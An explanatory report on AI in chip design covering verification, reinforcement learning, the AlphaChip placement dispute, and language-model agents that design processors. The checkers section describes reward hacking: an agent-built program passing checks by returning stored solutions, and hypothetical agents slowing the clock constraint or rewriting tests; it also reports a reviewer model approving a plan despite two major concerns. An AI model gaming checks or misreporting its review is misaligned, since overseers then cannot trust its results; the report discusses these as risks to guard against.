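# AI systems that design computer chips and learn from synthetic data, simulation and self-play

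## How chips are designed and how language models are trained

Chatbots, coding assistants and similar AI systems are large neural networks that run on chips designed largely for that purpose. AI systems now help design these chips. Earlier systems learned almost entirely from what people had written, drawn or recorded, but newer ones learn more and more from synthetic data, which is training data that a model or program has produced. Some of this data comes from simulators, and some from games that a system plays against copies of itself. This section outlines how an idea for a circuit becomes a file that a factory can use, and how a large body of text becomes a working model.

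### From specification to factory

An adder is about the smallest circuit that goes through every stage of chip design. The example here adds two 8-bit numbers.

Work starts with a specification in ordinary prose. For example, it may require a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and outputs a 9-bit sum (the ninth bit holds the final carry) on every tick of a 1 GHz clock, which ticks a billion times a second. The specification also sets targets for power, performance and area (PPA), which are how much electricity the circuit draws, how fast it runs and how much silicon it covers. People review the specification, and the review matters because most later checks only compare the design with it. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives "preserve throughput" as an example of a requirement that sounds clear but is ambiguous. It could mean one transfer in every cycle, an average rate under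 bursty traffic, or a limit on delay.

An engineer then writes register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the chip's logic clock cycle by clock cycle in a language such as Verilog. For the adder, the main line of code sets the output register to a plus b on each clock cycle. A program called a linter scans the code for mistakes without running it, much as a software compiler gives warnings.

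The next step is verification, which means checking that the design does what its specification says before the chip is manufactured. The usual method is simulation, in which software runs the RTL code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. An 8-bit adder has 2^16, or 65,536, possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator can try them all in under a second. A 64-bit adder has 2^128 pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many for any computer to try, so engineers test a sample. In the standard practice described in *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), an engineer sets the legal ranges, a tool generates millions of random inputs within them, and a "scoreboard" compares the design's outputs with those of a reference model. The alternative is formal verification, in which a program either proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input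 or finds a counterexample. These programs run out of capacity on large designs, so teams prove selected properties of selected blocks and simulate the rest.

Simulation slows down sharply as designs grow. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GSIM*, timed a widely used open-source simulator as it started the Linux operating system on four processor designs. The simulator ran at about 900,000 clock cycles a second on a small core designed by an undergraduate, and at about 900 on a large modern processor. At the slower speed, simulating one second of a 1 GHz chip's operation takes almost 13 days. Their own simulator was 7.34 times faster on the large processor, but would still take nearly two days. Hardware emulators, machines that reproduce the logic of the chip under test, are much faster but very expensive. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) gives speeds in the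 megahertz range for large chips. At 1 MHz, emulating one second of the 1 GHz chip's operation takes about 17 minutes.

Real projects repeat these runs many times. *Functional Verification for Endcap Concentrator ASICs in the High-Granularity Calorimeter Upgrade* (Lupi, Bergamin and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for two chips that handle data in a particle detector at CERN. For one of them, the final round of 6,000 tests on the RTL code took 33 hours with 32 tests running at a time, or roughly 11 minutes per test. Over the project, the team found 357 bugs in that chip before fabrication, 216 of them functional. Engineers also measure coverage, the share of the code and of the planned scenarios that the tests have exercised. When coverage is high enough and no serious bug remains open, they freeze the RTL code.

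Synthesis turns the frozen code into gates. A synthesis tool picks small ready-made circuits from the factory's library and records how they connect in a list called a netlist. One such circuit is the full adder, which adds one bit from each of two numbers and the carry from the position to its right, and outputs a sum bit and a new carry. If the bits are a and b and the incoming carry is c, the sum bit is a XOR b XOR c, and the new carry is 1 when at least two of the three are 1. Eight full adders in a row make the 8-bit adder. An equivalence checker then proves that the netlist and the RTL code compute the same function, and engineers repeat this check after each later change. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check can take only seconds, while a full run of the physical design tools takes hours.

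In physical design, tools place every gate at a position on the silicon and route the metal wires between them. The real delays are known only at this stage, because on advanced chips the wires add more delay than the gates. The slowest path through the circuit has to finish within one tick. In a simple adder that path is the carry, which may have to travel from the rightmost bit to the leftmost. Suppose each full adder needs 30 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to pass a carry on. Eight of them need 240 picoseconds, well within the 1,000 picoseconds of a 1 GHz tick, but 64 need 1,920, so the design fails. The tools can then substitute an adder that works out many carries in parallel. It is faster but uses more gates, and so more area and usually more power, which is an example of the PPA trade-off. Engineers call the process of making repeated adjustments until every path is fast enough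 "timing closure".

Timing closure can be slow, because a fix in one place often breaks something in another. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) describes repeated routing, simulation and verification delaying large designs by weeks. Simulating the netlist with its delays is also slower. Lupi's team took 40 hours to run the detector chip's 1,200 tests at this level, with each test taking about an hour.

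The team then runs final checks on the layout. One compares it with the factory's geometric rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between two wires. The most advanced factories have thousands of these rules, in manuals of more than 1,000 pages. Another check extracts the circuit from the drawn shapes and confirms that it matches the netlist. Others confirm that the chip still meets its timing requirements when it is hot, when the voltage drops or when the transistors turn out slower than usual, and that enough current reaches every part. In the step called tape-out, the team exports the layout file (GDSII), a geometric description of every layer, and sends it to the factory. Wong and colleagues say the first chips arrive after 8 to 12 weeks in one passage and 3 to 4 months in another.

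### What a leading chip costs

A mistake that isn't caught before tape-out is expensive to fix. A set of masks, the stencils used to print the chip's layers, costs tens of millions of dollars on an advanced process, and a corrected chip means at least some new masks and months more waiting. Most projects need a corrected chip. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 engineers, and only 5% of those working on custom chips reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools, does not claim to know why, but points out that chips now combine more processors, more software and more safety and security requirements.

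*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a report on an AI agent that designs processors, puts the usual cost of a new leading-edge chip at "well over $400M". It says a project takes 18 to 36 months and a team of hundreds, with verification "often estimated" at over half of the spending. Krishna, Krishna and Chin cite no source for these figures, and their company sells a product meant to reduce them. Other estimates vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports a figure from the consultancy International Business Strategies for the 2-nanometre generation of chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* questions the same consultancy's earlier figure of $542 million for a 5-nanometre chip, on the grounds that almost nobody could afford to make one at the time. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*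 describes startups that made 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software.

The share that goes to verification depends on what is counted. The $725 million estimate includes $154 million for verification, which is about 21% of the total, or about 37% excluding the $314 million for software. The Siemens survey puts verification at roughly half of project *time*, and *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts it at over 60% of the design cycle. A design cost of hundreds of millions of dollars seems right for the largest chips but not for many others, and checking a design seems to take about as much effort as creating it, perhaps more.

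### How a language model learns

A language model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. In pretraining, the developer feeds it text cut into short pieces called tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

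Training produces a model that continues text plausibly, but not necessarily correctly. In *LLMs in Digital EDA*, Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026) call the consequence for hardware a "syntax trap", in which RTL code can look correct, compile and even pass a simulation while still containing a timing error. Hardware languages are also rare in the training text. They make up less than 0.1% of public code because companies keep their designs private.

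Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as specifications paired with good RTL code. The model learns to imitate these examples, so they roughly limit what it can learn at this stage.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model makes several attempts at a task, something scores each attempt with a reward, and training makes the better attempts more probable. In a simple version, a model makes eight attempts at writing an adder, and two pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 0.25. Training raises the probability of the two passing answers in proportion to 0.75, the amount by which they beat the average, and lowers that of the other six in proportion to 0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so the tasks have to be easy enough for some attempts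 to pass. For hardware, as Youngman and colleagues describe, the reward can combine whether the code compiles, whether it behaves correctly, and the power, performance and area of the synthesized circuit.

The time needed to score each attempt limits learning. A machine that takes ten seconds per attempt can score 8,640 a day, while one that takes ten hours can score two. Tests of RTL code usually finish fast enough for learning by trial and error, but Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* that feedback on PPA can take days or weeks.

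### Checkers

A checker is anything outside the model that scores its output, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a simulator or the rules of a game. Yu's team at the chipmaker NVIDIA built one that compiles and simulates the RTL code a model writes, then uses a fixed rule to pass or fail the code based on the results. Only versions that pass are added to the project's accepted history. When a version fails, the model reads the error messages and tries again.

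A check establishes only what it tests, and a system that has to pass it may find a way to do so without doing the intended task. Zhu's group at Fudan University asked AI agents for a general program to optimize a certain type of circuit. The resulting program passed hundreds of checks by recognizing its inputs and returning stored solutions. The checks were accurate, since every circuit it returned worked, but the program was not a general optimizer. The group discovered this only when they tried inputs that had no stored solution. Yu and colleagues see the same danger in their own set-up, where the model can study failures on the same tests that decide the outcome. They recommend that benchmarks keep some tests hidden for the final score.

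The problem is worse if the model can alter the checker. An agent that has to meet a timing target could specify a slower clock in the constraints file, and one whose design fails a test could rewrite the test. Wang therefore argues that whoever proposes a change must have no control over the criteria for accepting it. Using a second model as judge may not be enough, since it can misread the specification in the same way as the first.

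Checkers also supply the field's most common measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. To estimate it, a tester draws n attempts from the model, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c correct ones. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized selections that contain no correct attempt. Say that 3 of 10 attempts are correct. For k = 1 the result is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 possible selections, of which 21 contain only failures, and 1 − 21/252 is about 0.92. (The more obvious calculation, 1 − 0.7^5, gives 0.83. That method comes out too low on average.)

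A good checker raises the chance of getting a correct adder from 30% to 92%, because it lets someone test all five attempts instead of picking one blindly. These rates depend on how correctness is checked, though. Youngman and colleagues cite a finding that 44.2% of the designs that had passed their simulation tests later failed a formal equivalence check.

### Two loops

Two loops connect chip design and language model training. In the chip loop, models help design better chips, which then run and train the next models. In the data loop, models produce text, code, solved problems or simulated experience, and developers train the next models on it. The loops overlap when the training data is hardware code. Zang and colleagues describe methods that generate synthetic RTL code in bulk to make up for private designs, which nobody outside the companies can train on. Some of these methods plant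 bugs in designs for a model to repair.

Both loops depend on a checker that the model does not control. Without one, flawed designs go to the factory and wrong answers go into the training data undetected. The chip loop is much slower because every cycle includes months in the factory, even if design gets faster. The data loop can run about as fast as the model can write and the checker can score its output.

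## Arranging a chip's blocks by reinforcement learning, and the dispute over AlphaChip

The best-known attempt to speed up the chip loop is a Google system later named AlphaChip, which does not use a language model. In 2021 a Google team reported in *Nature* that it had trained a neural network to arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human engineers. Specialists have argued ever since about whether the system beats older methods.

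### The placement problem

A chip contains millions of gates and some large ready-made blocks called macros, most of which are memories. Macro placement means choosing positions for these blocks so that none overlap. The gates then have to fit into the gaps, with enough room left to route the wires.

Even small cases are hard. The 2004 test circuit ibm01 has 246 macros, the largest 33 times the size of the smallest, and 7,269 nets (groups of points that must be wired together). Partcl and Hudson River Trading's *macro place challenge 2026*, a contest that uses this circuit and 16 others, estimates that such problems have about 10^800 possible placements. The aims also conflict, since packing connected blocks together shortens the wires but leaves less room to run them.

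Engineers had several methods for arranging blocks before 2021. Simulated annealing, from the 1980s, starts from any layout and tries random moves and swaps. It keeps those that improve the layout and, early on, some that worsen it, which lets it escape layouts that no single move can improve. Analytical placers such as RePlAce, from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), treat the blocks as electric charges that push each other apart, and move all of them at once. Cadence and other companies sell placement tools.

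### Google's method

Google's program divides the chip's area into a grid and groups the gates into clusters. A graph neural network treats the circuit as points (the blocks) joined by lines (the wires). It gives each block a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the lists of connected blocks, so that the numbers describe both the block and its connections. The program uses these numbers to place the macros one at a time, choosing a grid cell for each. It then positions the clusters with a simple simulation in which wires pull like springs, and computes a reward only after that.

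The network can also learn from earlier chips. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes how the team pretrained the network for 48 hours on 20 blocks of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and then trained it further on each new block. On Ariane, an open-source processor, a network without pretraining needed 48 hours to come close to the result the pretrained one reached in six.

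Full routing is too slow to run after every attempt, so the reward is the negative of an estimate called the proxy cost. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give the formula:

reward = −(wire length + γ × density + λ × congestion)

To measure wire length, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each net, adds the rectangle's width and height, divides the sum by the chip area's width plus height, and averages the results over all nets. Density is the average fullness of the fullest 10% of grid cells. Congestion is the average load on the wiring in the busiest 5% of places. The weights γ and λ set how much the last two count.

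Suppose a chip area of 10 by 10 units holds three blocks, with one net from A to B and another from B to C. A packed placement puts A at (2, 2), B at (4, 2) and C at (4, 5). The nets measure 2 and 3, so the wire length term is (2/20 + 3/20)/2 = 0.125, and we assume a density of 0.9 and a congestion of 1.1. A looser placement puts A at (2, 2), B at (7, 2) and C at (7, 8), which raises the wire length term to 0.275 but lowers density to 0.6 and congestion to 0.7. If density and congestion each have a weight of 0.5, the reward is −1.125 for the packed placement and −0.925 for the looser one, so the looser one is better. If each weight is 0.01, the rewards are −0.145 and −0.288, and the packed one is better.

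The *Nature* paper gives 0.01 for both weights, but Google engineers advised Cheng's group to use 0.5. The formula has no term for timing.

### The first outside tests

Google published its code as Circuit Training in January 2022, but supplied two key parts only as compiled programs and did not release the TPU blocks behind its main results. Cheng and Kahng's group at UCSD reverse-engineered the missing parts and ran the code on three open designs: Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324). They implemented each design in both a 45-nanometre and a 12-nanometre process, and used Cadence's software to finish and measure the layouts.

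Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than Google's method in four of the six cases and shorter wiring in five, while Google's method had the smaller total timing violation in four. Human experts beat Google's method on the two larger designs. On the 17 circuits from 2004, RePlAce had the lowest proxy cost every time, annealing came second and Google's method came last.

### Markov's charges and the reply

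Igor Markov, a specialist in chip placement, used these results and an unpublished study by other Google researchers to attack the *Nature* paper, first in a preprint, *The False Dawn* (2023), and then in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024). He argued that the Google team compared its method with a weak version of annealing and ran RePlAce on clustered circuits, which it was not intended for. The six hours did not include pretraining. The main results covered five private blocks, and the team did not disclose how many macros they had. The *Nature* paper did not mention that the program used starting positions from a commercial tool when it grouped the gates. Markov suspected that the pretraining data overlapped with the test blocks, and he alleged cherry-picking and misreporting.

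Goldie and Mirhoseini, the lead authors of the *Nature* paper and later the founders of the chip design company Ricursive Intelligence, rejected all of this in their reply with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Markov had offered no evidence of misconduct, they wrote, and the Google employee who first alleged fraud had told an investigator that he had none either. They also listed four faults in the UCSD tests:

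- Cheng's group did no pretraining, which Goldie and colleagues compare to judging a Go program that has never seen a game.
- It used 26 processes to collect experience where the *Nature* team used 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16.
- It stopped training before the results had levelled off, at least on the four designs for which it had published training curves.
- It tested 45- and 12-nanometre designs, although Google's method targets chips below 7 nanometres, where wiring gets congested sooner.

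Few participants in this dispute are neutral. Goldie and colleagues were defending their own system. They point out that Markov co-wrote the unpublished Google study and works for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. They accuse him of disclosing neither, although the April 2024 version of his preprint does name Synopsys. Kahng helped create RePlAce. According to Markov, Kahng also refereed the *Nature* paper and supervised Markov's doctorate.

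### The updated assessment

The UCSD group answered with new experiments in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review. They addressed most of the criticisms, but their claim that no gap remains on any of them is overstated.

They used the network that Google had pretrained on 20 TPU blocks and released in 2024. They raised the number of collecting processes to 256 but stayed at 8 GPUs. Google researchers had recommended an 8-GPU set-up in a follow-up paper and had found that more collectors speed up training without improving it, so the remaining difference probably matters little. They doubled the length of training and repeated runs that failed. They also added designs in an academic 7-nanometre process and Google's own 7-nanometre version of Ariane. On that last design, they scored 0.761,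 better than the 0.787 in Google's published run, which suggests that they ran the system correctly.

Google now recommends a newer program, DREAMPlace, for positioning the gate clusters. The group left it out of the main comparison because they wanted to test the original paper's method.

Annealing, which the group had also improved, reached the lowest proxy cost in six of nine cases. Google's method won the other three, which were the three versions of MemPool Group, the largest of these designs. Annealing gave shorter wiring than the pretrained AlphaChip in seven cases. AlphaChip did better on total timing violation in six cases by the authors' count, though the figures in their table support only five. Cadence's commercial tool produced the shortest wiring of all in eight. The results for BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre process show how far apart the methods can be:

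| Method | Wiring (metres) | Total timing violation (nanoseconds) | Proxy cost | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pretrained | 33.2 | 1,487 | 0.970 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 3,013 | 0.878 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 868 | 1.151 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's tool | 23.1 | 356 | 1.024 | 2.64 |
| Human expert | 25.9 | 322 | 1.263 | (under 12 hours' work) |

Lower is better in every column, and the last column counts one GPU as ten CPUs. AlphaChip and annealing both optimize the proxy cost directly. They got the best proxy costs here but the worst wiring and timing. The human expert had the worst proxy cost and the best timing.

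The proxy therefore looks like a large part of the problem. For 30 good layouts of Ariane, Cheng and colleagues compared the ranking by proxy cost with the ranking by final results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They got 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total timing violation. Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this test because it covered a single design and left out the poorer layouts. Both objections still apply, and leaving out poor layouts tends to weaken a correlation. But near the end of a run, an optimizer is choosing among good layouts, and the proxy gives it almost no guidance on their timing.

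Some of the new evidence favours Google. Starting positions from a commercial tool had shortened the wiring by 7% to 10% in the 2023 tests but gave no clear benefit in the new ones, so that criticism is now much weaker. Pretraining was also necessary on the hardest case, four copies of Ariane with 532 macros in all, where a network trained from scratch never converged. The pretrained network converged after 189 hours, but annealing took only 10 hours and used 12% less wire.

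### *Nature*'s addendum and Google's chips

*Nature* put a warning on the paper in September 2023 and opened an investigation. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor concluded in April 2024 that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors, who also released the pretrained network. The addendum includes a test in which leaving out the starting positions did not worsen the results. A reader commenting on *Updates Spark Uproar*, a 2024 news article in Communications of the ACM, objected that this test used a single, sparsely filled new block. The investigation counts against the charge of misconduct, but it did not produce a comparison that outsiders could repeat. Google declined the magazine's request for benchmark results, and Cheng's group knew of no successful published reproduction from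 outside Google as of November 2025.

Google's other evidence is its own use of the system. According to Goldie and colleagues, engineers used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in its successor, Trillium, as well as 7 in the Axion processor. In a 2020 blind test on 20 TPU blocks, Google's engineers preferred AlphaChip's layouts to one commercial tool's by 13 to 4 and to another's by 15 to 1, with ties on the rest. Markov suggests that Google may have used its own product on blocks where quality mattered little. Goldie and colleagues call that absurd, given what Google spends on TPUs, and say it took a long time to persuade the TPU team.

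Google probably would not keep using layouts that made its chips worse, but the counts do not show how much the chips improved, or whether well-tuned annealing would have done as well on the same blocks. AlphaChip seems to be a usable tool that has not shown an advantage in any test open to outsiders.

### Benchmarks and contests in 2026

Later learned placers have had similar problems. *Benchmarker* (Rana, Bacchav and colleagues, 2026) found that one conference paper gave a system called ChiPFormer a wire length score of 1.67, and another, two years later, gave it 3.35. RePlAce scores about 2.15, so ChiPFormer is clearly better by the first score and much worse by the second, and its layouts are not available to check. A reported gain in this field depends on which baseline the researchers chose, how well they tuned it and how much computing each method received, so other people can judge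 the gain only if they can run the test themselves.

The 2026 contest removed much of this doubt by giving every team the same 17 circuits from 2004, scoring program and machine, and at most an hour per circuit. Its baselines, taken from the 2023 tests, were average proxy costs of 2.13 for annealing and 1.46 for RePlAce. Circuit Training without pretraining averaged 2.43 in those tests. By early June, the leaderboard of Partcl and Hudson River Trading listed 73 entries ahead of RePlAce, though the judges had not yet verified many of them. The leader's score was 0.985.

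One team has since reported a verified score of 0.951. Naveen Venkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First* explains that the team's program generated several starting layouts, some with an analytical placer, and then improved the most promising by local search. In the logged GPU runs, it tried 11.7 million changes and kept the 2% that passed its checks. Much of the computation ran on GPUs, but unlike AlphaChip, the program did not use a trained network to choose positions.

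Under the rules, the seven best entries go through a full set of open-source layout tools, on designs that include one or two the teams have never seen. The main prize depends on the resulting timing and area, so a low proxy cost is not enough to win it.

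## Language models that write hardware code and run the design tools

AlphaChip and its rivals handle one step of physical design. Language models can attempt almost every step of chip design, because specifications, RTL code, tool scripts and error messages are all text. At first they wrote only short pieces of code. Since late 2025, agents (programs in which a language model runs tools, reads the output and chooses what to do next) have taken small processors from a written specification to a layout file. However, most attempts still fail on benchmarks that cover the same stages.

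### Writing Verilog in one attempt

NVIDIA's ChipNeMo, from 2023, was one of the first language models adapted to chip design. NVIDIA continued the pretraining of a general model on chip-design documents and code. The resulting model helped engineers by answering questions, writing scripts for design tools and summarizing bug reports.

NVIDIA researchers also created VerilogEval, which became the standard test of hardware code. Its second version has 156 tasks. Each task is to write a small circuit in Verilog, which the tester simulates to check that it works. *Accelerating Design Verification with AI Agents*, a set of slides from ChipAgents, which sells chip-design agents, lists 113 correct answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, working alone. NVIDIA's agent VerilogCoder got 147, and in January 2025 ChipAgents (2025) announced 152 for its own agent.

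Much of this improvement probably came from tools. According to NVIDIA, VerilogCoder divides a task into subtasks and, when a simulated output is wrong, traces the signal backwards through the code to find the cause. A model working alone has to get the code right without running it. But a good model connected to tools in a crude loop can do worse than a single well-prompted answer.

Scores on VerilogEval are now so high that it can hardly separate one good system from another. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is harder, with 44 realistic modules that have other modules nested inside them, 89 debugging cases, and 132 tasks in which the language model writes a reference model to check a design against. Another successor is NVIDIA's Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems (CVDP). An agent built by Yu and colleagues, a separate team at NVIDIA, used 6.0 million tokens to reach its best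 results on three older test suites combined, and 203.9 million on nine categories of CVDP. Most of these tokens were repeated input, which takes little compute to process, but the 34-fold difference gives some idea of how easy the older tests had become.

### Simulation results as reward

Siddharth Garg of New York University, quoted in NYU's *Towards Multi-Agent Systems In EDA*, said that hardware agents were behind in 2025 partly because public hardware data was scarce. He added that power, performance, area and wiring congestion are much harder to measure than the rewards in software engineering.

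Reinforcement learning avoids part of the shortage because it needs no example answers and can use simulation results as the reward. ChipMATE trains several agents together by reinforcement learning, and *RTL-Interact* (2026) trains models to use design tools while working on several kinds of RTL task.

Developers can make sure that some attempts earn a reward by starting with easy tasks and moving on to harder ones (curriculum learning), or by giving partial credit for code that compiles or passes some of the tests (reward shaping). *AIChipBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design AI accelerators, cites work in which the company Architect Labs studied both methods for RTL code.

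Giving a model partial credit for the share of tests its circuit passes can reward a useless circuit almost as much as a correct one. Suppose the task is a circuit that outputs 1 when two 8-bit numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. Two random 8-bit numbers are equal once in 256 times on average, so a circuit that always outputs 0 passes about 99.6% of random tests. A correct circuit would receive only slightly more reward, unless many tests with equal inputs are added.

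A circuit that passes simulation can still miss its power, performance and area targets, or break the rules for exchanging signals with its neighbours in a case that no test covered. *ChipArc* (2026) therefore adds tools that synthesize, place and route each candidate and measure its timing and energy. It also uses a formal tool to prove that the circuit follows some of the signalling rules for every possible input over a limited number of clock cycles. The system keeps a change only when these tools report an improvement, regardless of how the model rates it.

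### Design Conductor's processor

The best-documented complete design is a processor from Design Conductor, an agent made by the startup Verkor. Verkor ran the agent in December 2025 on language models that the company did not name. The agent's only instructions were a 219-word document, though it also had manuals, a compiler and other tools.

The short document specified a 32-bit processor that follows RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor executes. The processor had to have a five-stage pipeline and average at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The goals were a clock speed of 1.6 GHz and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a benchmark for small processors. The document also named the layout tools and required the agent to compare its design with Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

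A five-stage pipeline works like an assembly line. Its stages fetch an instruction from memory, decode it, execute it, access memory if necessary and write the result to a register (a small store inside the processor). Up to five instructions are in progress at once, which makes the processor faster but creates conflicts between instructions.

The agent began with a design proposal, which it updated throughout the project. The proposal described each stage's work and possible conflicts, such as an instruction needing a result that an earlier instruction has not yet written. A second model session then reviewed the plan for the multiplier by tracing seven situations by hand, cycle by cycle. It approved the plan "with minor concerns", although it had listed two major ones.

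Next the agent wrote RTL code and tests for each module in turn, going on only when the tests passed. It then joined the modules, ran whole programs on the simulated design, and compared the design's register contents and memory accesses with Spike's. The programs included CoreMark and MD5, a standard calculation that reduces a file to a short fingerprint.

Krishna and colleagues published the agent's log of one bug. The third value that the design wrote to a register was wrong. According to Spike, the processor should have written 0x3224 to register 2, but it wrote 0x300c to register 5 (0x marks a hexadecimal number). The agent had a trace from the simulator, which records how the signals change over time. It turned the trace into a table of 403 signals and compared the actual writes with the expected ones using a short Python script. Then it decoded the program around the error:

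1. The instruction at address 0x2008 was a jump to 0x2020, so the instructions at 0x200c and 0x2010 should never have run.
2. A pipeline fetches the next instructions before it has finished with the jump. When the jump reached the execute stage, the instruction from 0x200c was already right behind it. The processor has to cancel such instructions, which engineers call flushing the pipeline.
3. In the trace, the signal for a jump was on and the target address was right. One cycle later, however, the instruction from 0x200c was in the execute stage.
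4. Two cycles after that, it wrote its result. This type of instruction adds a constant to its own address, and 0x200c + 0x1000 is 0x300c, the wrong value in the list.

The processor detected the jump correctly but failed to flush. The published design proposal calls for a flush after a jump, which suggests that the mistake was in the code, not the plan. Tests of single modules could easily miss a bug like this because it involves how the stages work together. After such a diagnosis, the agent would write a fix and rerun the tests.

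Once all the programs matched Spike, the agent turned to timing closure, reading the timing reports from the layout tools and changing the RTL code in response. It took several versions through to a layout file. Some lost one cycle whenever the program branched, and others lost two. Losing only one cycle requires making the branch decision earlier, which lengthens the slowest path through the circuit. After completing both kinds, the agent found that the faster branch was worth the longer path. It also designed a multiplier with four balanced steps.

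Verkor stopped the run after about 12 hours. The best version met its timing requirements at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the goal, and scored 3261 on CoreMark, or about 2.2 points per megahertz. The fastest published version of the open-source VexRiscv processor scores 2.57 points per megahertz, though with different memory and compiler settings, so the agent's processor looks competent but ordinary.

Nobody has manufactured the processor. The layout uses ASAP7, an academic kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process, and the clock speed would be different on a real process. The published area leaves out the caches, the fast memories that every such processor needs. Krishna and colleagues call the processor "Linux-capable", but the programs they name are CoreMark and MD5.

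Krishna and colleagues also report the agent's errors. It often began with a circuit that was much too slow and noticed the problem only when it received the timing report. Once, when the design missed its timing target, the agent started a major rebuild of the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. It also sometimes read Verilog as if it were ordinary software, in which each line runs after the one before. In one case it predicted that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path. But the lines describe circuits that exist at the same time, and a single line that multiplies two numbers can become thousands of gates, with a longer delay than ten lines of simple logic. Krishna and colleagues attribute this confusion to the large amount of software in the models' training data. The agent eventually corrected these mistakes using the timing reports, but this took extra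 time and tokens.

Hsu achieved a similar result at low cost in *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with some planning by Claude Opus 4.6, on one desktop computer. Four runs, each starting from a specification of 50 to 100 lines, took 2 hours 34 minutes and used $9.80 worth of tokens. The agent first designed a simple processor that finishes each instruction in one cycle, and checked it against Spike on 40 standard tests. It then used that processor as the reference for a five-stage version, which reached 1.50 GHz on ASAP7 at the first attempt. A later run missed a stricter target, but the tools calculated a limit of 1.55 GHz for the design.

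Unlike Verkor's processor, Hsu's has no multiplier. Hsu also did not run CoreMark or formally prove that the final netlist matched the RTL code, and no run was repeated. Even so, the experiment suggests that producing a basic RISC-V layout does not require a specialized company.

Models had also contributed to designs that went to a factory. Hsu mentions Chip-Chat, an earlier project that reached a small tape-out with extensive human guidance.

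### Larger designs and programmable hardware

Some engineers objected to Verkor's first result, arguing that the models had probably seen open-source RISC-V processors in training. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) call this argument "specious" in *Design Conductor 2.0*. The objection seems reasonable for a five-stage processor, which is a textbook design, but it applies much less to their next project.

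That project, VerTQ, is an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the intermediate results that a language model stores about the text it has read. The team knew of no earlier hardware version of TurboQuant. Over about 80 hours, a rebuilt agent using models from April 2026 planned the architecture, wrote and tested the RTL code, and fitted the design to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a ready-made chip that users can reconfigure by loading a file. The design met its target clock speed of 125 MHz. A version with eight parallel units contains 5,129 floating-point units, and the team estimates that it would cover 5.7 square millimetres in a 16-nanometre process.

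The agent simulated the accelerator with data from all 36 layers of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, but used only 64 tokens of text because the team had too few servers for more. Krishna and colleagues report testing VerTQ only in simulation, not on a physical board.

Much of the debugging concerned rounding. The circuit uses less precise arithmetic than the software it imitates, so small differences are normal, and the agent had to trace each one to check whether it was harmless. One came from a real bug in the unit that computes exponentials, which used a polynomial that was too inaccurate for some inputs. The agent replaced it with a fifth-degree one. A higher degree can be much more accurate. For example, the standard series for e^−1 gives 0.3333 when it stops at the third degree and 0.3667 at the fifth, while the true value is 0.3679.

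The team describes three other designs by the same agent. The table compares their cost with that of the first processor.

| Design | What the agent checked it against | Token cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First processor | Spike | 1× | 1× |
| 32-bit floating-point adder | NumPy, a Python library | 2.1× | 0.75× |
| Encryption circuit | A Python cryptography library | 4× | 4× |
| New function for a network switch | Testbenches it developed for the switch | 0.8× | 0.3× |
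| VerTQ | Python versions of the algorithm | 12× | 6.7× |

The adder is tiny, but it cost twice as much as a whole processor because most of the effort went into verification. The agent tested 918,000 of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 possible input pairs, including awkward cases that it chose on purpose. The adder reached 896 MHz on an FPGA, above the team's target of 800 MHz.

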